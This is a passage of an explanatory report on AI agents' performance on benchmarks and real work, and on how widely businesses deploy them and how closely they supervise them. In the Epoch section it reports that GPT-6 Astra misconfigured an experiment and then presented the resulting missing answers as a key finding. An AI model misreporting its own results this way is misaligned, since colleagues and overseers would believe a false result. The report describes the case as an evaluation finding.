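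That last condition matters because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that this works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for every task in METR's original suite. Agents could therefore be improving faster on these tasks than on work that needs a person's judgment. The November update included some tasks that need such judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on them and a similar gap in OpenAI's own use of its models.

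Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in several other areas, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Human time may not be a useful measure in some fields. When METR applied the method to questions about videos, it found little relationship between how long a question took people and how often models answered it correctly.

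### A time horizon for XCON

The same method can be applied hypothetically to XCON, the expert system that the computer maker DEC used to configure orders. If the test consisted only of those orders, and configuring one by hand took about an hour (roughly the time DEC's experts spent checking one), XCON's 50% horizon would already have been at least an hour in 1979, when it configured at least 76% of a sample correctly. In 1986 its reported accuracy was 95 to 98%, so its 95% horizon would have been about an hour, compared with about four minutes for GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

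XCON would have scored zero on METR's tasks. It had rules about computer parts but could not read instructions, so it would have failed even the task of picking out the shell script, which takes a person three seconds. More development would not have helped, because all the rules DEC added over the years were for configuring computers. The logistic curve would not suit XCON either, because its success depended on whether its rules covered the parts in an order, not on how long the order would have taken a person.

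A process-automation robot would not have a longer time horizon either. Each month, the robots at the phone company O2 did work that would have taken people thousands of hours, but METR would count each transfer of a number to a new SIM card as a separate, short task.

Kwa and colleagues stress that a time horizon is specific to a particular set of tasks and a particular group of people. XCON's one-hour horizon therefore does not make it more capable than GPT-4, whose horizon on METR's tasks was about four minutes. Unlike XCON, GPT-4 and its successors attempted more than a hundred varied tasks without anyone writing rules for each one. The growth from four minutes to about a working week is progress in general ability within software and related fields, which the older programs did not have.

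The figure is much less useful for predicting how an agent will do at a particular job. Changing a hotel booking takes a person only a few minutes, yet the best model tested by Li and colleagues failed about a third of the time on simulated office tasks that included such changes. Neither the model's developers nor a hotel considering using it could have learned this from a time horizon on software tasks.

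## How agents perform on real work

Several organisations have tested agents on work that somebody needed, including freelance commissions, the daily tasks of a research institute and changes to widely used software. People who know the work usually judge the results, which makes these tests slower and smaller than automatically graded ones. But the tests come closer to what a customer would pay for.

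### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelance professionals completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's. The main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

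When the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs released the index in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

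| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | About 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores of 2.5% and 15.8% come from different harnesses as well as different models, so better models explain only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding harness and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for a project. A second agent reviewed the results as a demanding client might, and the first revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget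 was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Comparisons within one set of results are safer, and in Anthropic's November table Fable 5.2 still scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the failures are easy to miss. One client supplied a scanned floor plan and wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to come from was crude and misshapen. Another client wanted an engagement ring remodelled with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than those of earlier models, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were below professional standard.

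The Center tried to automate the judging with an agent that opens and inspects both sets of files. It tuned this judge on older models until it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track relative progress. The Center attributes the overestimates to agents' lack of skill with professional software, which they need for judging projects as well as for doing them.

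If a client had given all 240 projects to Fable 5.2, about 99 of the results would have been good enough and 141 would not. A person would have had to open the files to tell which were which.

The index's results are also a reason not to apply time horizons to remote work in general. METR's method assumes that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but in the Center's mid-2026 results, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The agents still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. They finished other work, including some digital art and coding, in minutes when a person would have needed hours.

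### A research institute's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested whether agents can do its own staff's jobs. In an early test by Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test based on work that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

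An agent has to find the background information it needs, as an employee would, and Epoch grades the result by the standards it applies to staff. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task to the agent. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean agents are 65% of the way to doing the work alone. The agents may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

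A percentage can be a poor measure of the damage a mistake does. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A colleague who read only the write-up would have believed a false result, which is worse than an obviously unfinished experiment. Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design was much less serious. It had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, and anyone who looked at the chart would have seen the problem.

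*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on Epoch's tasks. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once agents learn them, agents will keep failing the tasks that are left, however much of the daily work they have taken over. The November result is therefore good evidence about the remaining tasks, but not about the share of Epoch's work that still needs people.

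### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has data on many more tasks because its researchers use coding agents all day. Its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses an AI classifier to identify what a researcher asked an agent to do and whether the agent succeeded. The analysis groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excludes those with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI updated its method for a second report in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

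| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not come only from better agents. The success rate could go up if researchers have learned what agents do well and choose suitable tasks, or down if they have come to trust agents and hand over harder ones. The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. But the estimated times partly account for length, and the figures cannot show which effect was stronger.

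The rates for unaided work also leave out a great deal of useful work that agents complete with human help. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The total success rate on those tasks was therefore more than twice the unaided rate. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work may still save its user several hours.

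This helps to explain why OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a hypothetical survey described by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. Such answers don't measure productivity, but they suggest that researchers found the agents useful.

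Facebook's assistant M also needed human help, which came from contractors hired to provide it. At OpenAI, the person who wanted the work done steps in, so partly finished work is much easier to use.

### Work that needs judgment

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether an idea for an experiment is worth the effort. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require this kind of judgment in METR's November update. In one, agents designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

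Both results fit the pattern at Epoch, where agents were better at clearly defined coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind Princeton's reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results did not surprise him and that much more work was needed. Designing a useful evaluation is also hard for people, and a score of zero does not show whether the best attempts were nearly usable or worthless.

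Programming involves judgment that automatic tests don't measure. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves a problem if its code change passes the tests for that problem. In a real project, a maintainer also decides whether to accept the change. Maintainers want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and does not break anything else.

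METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The changes came from five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where such projects normally review changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

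Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower than under automatic marking.

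Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the original problem even though they passed the tests. The mix of problems improved over time, and most of the gain between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, who normally can, could not respond to the maintainers' comments, so the finding does not mean that agents cannot write acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions might resolve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

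There is some evidence that maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. This difference in growth is much less certain than the gap between approval and the scores. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was no longer statistically significant. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than the scores.

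Conventions that a maintainer can write down may be easy to add to an agent's instructions, just as XCON's developers quickly adapted the system to how DEC's factory handled incomplete orders. It is less clear how anyone would write down what makes an evaluation useful.

### How far benchmark horizons exceed working ones

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam tries to measure the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work. Forecasters use the ECI to extrapolate METR's time horizons, which gives the best model of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. From data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that they would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times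 that for Google.

Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving. One of his examples is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly reaches superhuman ability. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than that scenario or the METR trend predicts.

The success rates in the table above allow a rough check. Suppose the tasks in each band were typically near its middle, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's logistic curve, drawn through those two points, gives these horizons:

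| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. Both use OpenAI's data, so the agreement supports his arithmetic but not the data. The curve is also based on only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in either band.

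If the calculation is roughly right, however, the speed of improvement depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is a little slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved. This would mean that agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

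Naam records three replies from critics. The first is that the ECI may be an unsuitable index for this purpose. METR's direct measurements do suggest a shorter horizon. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week. If that figure is for 50% success, the usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would put its 80% horizon at about seven to ten hours, which is still 33 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes.

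Other critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. The 26.7-hour figure is for the best model from any developer, while the working horizons come from OpenAI and Google. When Naam used matching models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, so much of the difference in the larger ratios came from comparing different models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot tell whether its agents do better in daily use.

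The last reply is that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible. METR's tasks are meant to have a solution, but a researcher may ask for something that no one could do, or leave out information that the agent needs. If three in ten of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 66% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and 50% in the longer one. The same curve would then give an 80% horizon of about 80 minutes, five times the earlier estimate. Even under this generous assumption, impossible tasks would explain only part of the 33-fold gap.

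Much of the remaining gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures could come from whose time they count. METR times people who are new to a project, and on some of its own programming jobs they took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the project, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might count as an hour or more on METR's scale. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect or of the share of impossible tasks in OpenAI's data.

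Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat a 26.7-hour horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand to an agent. It is weaker evidence that METR's charts are wrong, because those charts cover well-specified tasks and use a different human baseline. His evidence on growth matters more for forecasts, but it covers only a few months, when both the agents and the work people gave them were changing.

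### People working with agents

Most of these tests measure what an agent produces alone. Many users instead work alongside an agent and correct it as they go, so METR has also run trials that measure how much faster people work with AI.

In the first study, between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). This result applies to the tools of early 2025, though people still quote it as if it described today's agents.

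METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slight slowdown.

Many developers in the trial no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part, a problem the first trial had largely avoided. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to risk working without AI.

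The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes this kind of trial as unreliable for current tools, but thinks newer models probably speed developers up.

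*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the same data and estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers held back were similar to this second group, including them would have raised the average only modestly. But developers had the strongest reason to hold back the most extreme cases, such as the 20-hour job, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can show how much AI would have shortened those.

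METR tried a different design in November 2026. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of making a script that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Each participant had eight hours of working time, not counting time spent waiting for the agent. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

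Everyone had an agent and nobody chose the task, so participants had no reason to hold back their best candidates for automation. But the design compares two models and cannot show how much faster people work with either one than without AI, so the 1.8-fold gain does not reverse or update the 19% slowdown. A script's running time is also easy to measure, and an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that make the script faster. The gain might be much smaller on work like Epoch's research plans, where someone has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong before its results are useful.

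## How widely agents are deployed and how much they may do alone

Estimates of the share of companies that used AI in 2026 range from about a fifth to more than two thirds. Few of these estimates report agent use separately, and those that do often put in one group companies that have tried an agent, run one every day, run many, or let one act without approval.

### One shop, counted four ways

Suppose an online shop with 300 employees has tried agents for five jobs over the past year, including issuing refunds, writing product descriptions and forecasting stock. It kept only the refund agent, which it now uses every day. The agent issues refunds of up to $20 by itself, and a clerk approves anything larger.

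| What a survey counts | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Having tried an agent | Yes, for five jobs |
| Running an agent in regular operation | Yes, one |
| Running many agents | No |
| Letting an agent act without approval | Yes up to $20, no above it |

If researchers ask only whether a business "uses AI agents", the shop, a competitor that tested one for a week and a bank that runs 200 all answer yes. Whether people approve the agent's actions is harder to answer with a yes or no. If most refunds are below $20, the agent handles most requests alone, but the manager could still truthfully report that people approve the important ones.

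### Official surveys

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% had. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the figure at once, so the old and new results are not directly comparable.

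On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Businesses had expected slower growth, and their plans pointed to about 22% by autumn, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). In October the Bureau reworded the question again, this time to comply with an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%.

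In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the last six surveys before the October rewording and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four.

These figures measure the use of AI in general, not of agents specifically. The questionnaire used until October mentioned "virtual agents" only as one example of AI, alongside voice recognition and machine learning. The shop that uses an agent for refunds therefore counts the same as a florist who used a chatbot to write an advertisement.

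Most businesses that used AI did so in limited ways, according to a longer set of questions the Bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of these businesses used AI in only one to three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds used it solely to help with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. About 117,000 businesses answered, but the response rate was only about 10%, and those that answered may differ from those that did not.

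DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses in spring 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. Sixteen per cent used AI, and 7% of those used "agentic AI", or about 1% of all the businesses. These figures are more than a year and a half old, so they are more useful as a starting point than as a description of late 2026. The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who might not have known about tools that other staff had started using on their own.

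In the second quarter of 2026, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI in the past year, and that 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots. That is about 5% of all businesses, but it includes businesses using scripted chatbots as well as those using language-model agents.

Surveys of executives produce much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics explains that such surveys count any use anywhere in a firm, and that results also depend on the size of the firms included. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had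 not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

Estimates of agent adoption can change greatly depending on how much weight each firm gets. Imagine 99 shops with five employees each and one bank with 50,000. If only the bank runs agents, 1% of the firms use them, but that 1% employs 99% of the workers. Official surveys usually report the share of firms, which is a good measure of how many businesses have adopted agents but a poor measure of how many people work alongside them.

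### Surveys that ask about agents

The consultancy McKinsey has asked specifically about agents two years in a row. It counts a system as an agent only if it can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people, collected in May and June.

| Use of agents, mid-2026 | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller organisations |
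|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 41% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 33% | 37% |
| Scaling in at least one function | 40% | 22% |

A year earlier, 27% of the large organisations and 21% of the smaller ones were scaling agents, so nearly all the growth came from large organisations. These make up a far larger share of McKinsey's sample than of the economy, with 36% of respondents working for companies that earn over $1 billion a year. That helps explain why McKinsey's figures are so much higher than the British ministry's 1%, though the year between the two surveys also matters.

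A company can be scaling agents in one department and have none elsewhere. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists McKinsey's results for 11 business functions. The share of respondents scaling agents is highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%. The 11 shares add up to 84%, and a little under 30% of all respondents were scaling agents in at least one function, so those respondents' companies were doing so in about three functions on average.

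Evidence from developers' tools shows a much stronger concentration in software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 published tools for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools but 90% of downloads. Programmers are also the most likely to download tools from public code repositories, so these figures probably undercount agents that companies connect privately to their own systems. But coding agents have certainly spread quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study.

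Stein also sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it, or act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Most tools that act were for moderate-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

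More agents can therefore change things outside themselves, but the figures do not measure how many may do so without human approval. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how its users configure it, and a refund tool works the same way whether or not a clerk has to confirm each payment. People may also download a tool and never use it.

### How many steps agents take before a person intervenes

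The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from people who build agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in pilots.

Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. With so few answers, the margin of error on the 68% figure would be about 12 percentage points even in a random sample.

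An agent with a ten-step limit could handle the water bottle refund from start to finish, because it took only three tool calls and a few messages. The limit would matter much more for a coding agent, which may run hundreds of commands to fix one fault. A low step count therefore shows that most of these agents did short pieces of work between human decisions, but not that people did most of the work.

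Sixteen of the 20 systems described in the interviews followed a sequence that their developers had laid out in advance, which would make many of them workflows by Anthropic's definition. One prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent chooses how to complete each stage but cannot change the order. Another suggests repairs when a company's computer systems fail, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Only one system could explore freely, and its developers kept it in an isolated environment with automatic tests.

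Human review was also the most common check. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods. The 74% includes experts who check an agent during development as well as staff who approve its work in daily use, so it is not the share of actions that a person approves. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on users' reactions, expert opinion and comparisons between versions.

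Pan and colleagues conclude that teams make agents dependable mainly by limiting them. An agent that can only read data cannot damage it, and an agent that serves a company's own staff, as about half of the surveyed systems did, has someone nearby to notice its mistakes. Pan and colleagues think supervision may remain a deliberate part of the design even when models improve, and the teams did not necessarily see it as temporary.

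The researchers recruited respondents largely from agent conferences, online courses and their own networks, and they describe the results as a picture of leading practice, not an estimate for all agents. Less experienced companies might supervise their agents more closely or have fewer safeguards. The models have also improved a great deal since November 2025. No later study has repeated the questions with a comparable group, so it is unknown how much the ten-step figure has changed.

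The British ministry's survey gives a broader but less precise comparison. Among businesses using any kind of AI in spring 2025, 84% applied at least some human input or checking to its output, and 2% applied none.

Programmers give their agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

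That increase was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic calls the difference between what models could do alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells the agent, and some of that difference may be sensible caution. Granting autonomy is also unusually low-risk in software, because tests catch many errors and programmers can restore an earlier version, whereas a company cannot take back an email that a customer has read.

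### Permission to change live systems

In 2026 the technology publication VentureBeat asked companies about letting agents put new code or settings into live systems after automated checks alone, a particularly risky form of autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents allowed this or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%.

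The combined figure includes plans as well as current practice. VentureBeat's August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked for organisations with autonomous agents. In that group, 32% already allowed some low-risk changes without human review, 24% were building towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and most of those in August were different people from those in July. The fall of 19 points therefore may not mean that people changed their minds. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large between two random samples of about 118 people, but these samples were not random.

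Plumb reports that final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. They were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the August figure slightly. Among decision-makers alone, the share willing to allow such changes fell from 88% in July to 61% in August.

Other differences between the July and August groups could still explain the result. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools appeared to rise from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August group probably included many more OpenAI customers, or differed in some related way. The two groups could also have differed in their attitude to human review.

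Different answers from two groups surveyed a month apart cannot establish a trend. Several more surveys with similar results would be much stronger evidence of a real change, and surveying the same companies again would be better still. The August survey is stronger evidence that companies disagreed, since about a third already allowed some unreviewed changes and more than two fifths had no plans to.

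The respondents had reason to be careful. Of those whose organisations tested AI products before release, 61% said that in the previous year at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This is the share of respondents who reported any such failure, not the share of releases that failed.

### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

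In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor risk controls. People often misquote this forecast as a count of projects that have already failed.

Some later reports offer only weak confirmation. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) describes a report in which more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. That figure counts firms, not projects, and covers all AI, not only agents. If every firm had ten projects and half the firms dropped one each, firms would have cancelled only 5% of projects. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the energy research company Wood Mackenzie found 88% of its own AI trials had never reached widespread use. But many trials are meant only to test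 an idea, and one company cannot represent the rest.

The rise in McKinsey's figures does not refute Gartner's forecast either. A company that starts ten agent projects, cancels five and keeps five has exceeded the forecast cancellation rate, yet has five more agents than before. A fair test would be to follow a large group of projects from their start and record what happened to each. Without such a test, and with a year still to go, the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

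Even a 40% cancellation rate would not clearly set agents apart from older software. Most of the commercial expert systems that Gill traced fell out of use within about five years, and Ernst & Young reported that up to half of first robotic process automation (RPA) projects failed. Cancelling a trial after two months also costs much less than abandoning a system that staff have relied on for years.

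### Three deployments

DBS, a Singapore bank, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, the documents that bankers use to decide on loans, but bankers remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica includes DBS in a survey of deployments outside the technology industry and warns that most of the published results come from suppliers or the companies themselves.

The ride-hailing company Lyft gives its customer-service agents more freedom. Staff who know the support work write instructions for agents that deal with simple requests, and engineers review the instructions before release. Cases involving fraud or safety go to people. In other cases, Lyft avoids prescribing every step because its engineers found that tight scripts stopped agents from handling unforeseen situations.

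Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its deployment of a customer-service assistant. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two thirds of its chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

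Klarna relied less on the assistant but kept it, so the project as a whole did not fail. The early figures had measured how many chats the assistant handled and how quickly, so they were a poor guide to the harder conversations, in which customers most wanted a person.

### Agents inside RPA products

Many companies can use agents without buying a separate product, because their existing automation software now includes them. In Weber's examples, the agent blocks in robotic process automation and workflow platforms summarise a message, draft a reply or send a request to the right employee. Users insert these blocks between their existing fixed steps.

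In the refund example, an agent block could read the customer's email and extract the order number, and the old robot could then enter it in the order system. Nobody would have to turn the request into a row of data first. Changes to the screen could still break the robot, and it could also process a wrong number from the agent without catching the error.

Some of these platforms let users add checkpoints where a person inspects the agent's work, either in every case or only when the case is critical or the agent's confidence is low. Weber notes that nobody inspects intermediate results outside the checkpoints. A confidence threshold therefore works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that on general tasks, the confidence of one of the most accurate models was barely better than guessing as a sign of whether it was wrong.

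A company that adds one such block has an agent in regular operation by most surveys' definitions, even if it has not changed who approves the refund.

### How fast adoption has been

Companies have adopted agents quickly compared with earlier software. The comparison below is approximate because each technology was measured differently.

| Technology | Starting point | Later level of use |
|---|---|---|
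| Internet | 14% of American adults in 1995 | About half in 2000 |
| RPA | First Blue Prism product in 2003 | 53% of organisations in Deloitte's survey had started by 2017 |
| Facebook's chatbots | Platform opened in April 2016 | 100,000 bots about a year later |
| Language-model agents | Early customer-service agents in 2024 | 73% of large and 59% of smaller organisations in McKinsey's survey at least experimenting by mid-2026 |

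By these figures, agents took about two years to reach a level of first use that RPA reached in about 14. The choice of starting date exaggerates the difference, because RPA was little known for its first decade and then spread rapidly. McKinsey's respondents were also probably more interested in AI than the average manager. Facebook's chatbots grew fastest, but most could do little beyond their scripts, so rapid early growth is weak evidence that a technology will become dependable.

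Agents spread quickly partly because people can reach them through software they already have. An agent may be added as a button in an office program, and it takes instructions in ordinary language. By contrast, using the internet in 1995 required a computer, a modem and a connection, and an RPA customer had to build a robot for each procedure. The ONS found that British industries most commonly adopted AI through free software and software bought from outside suppliers. It also found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while only 35% of businesses with at least ten employees reported using it, which suggests that many people started before their employers did.

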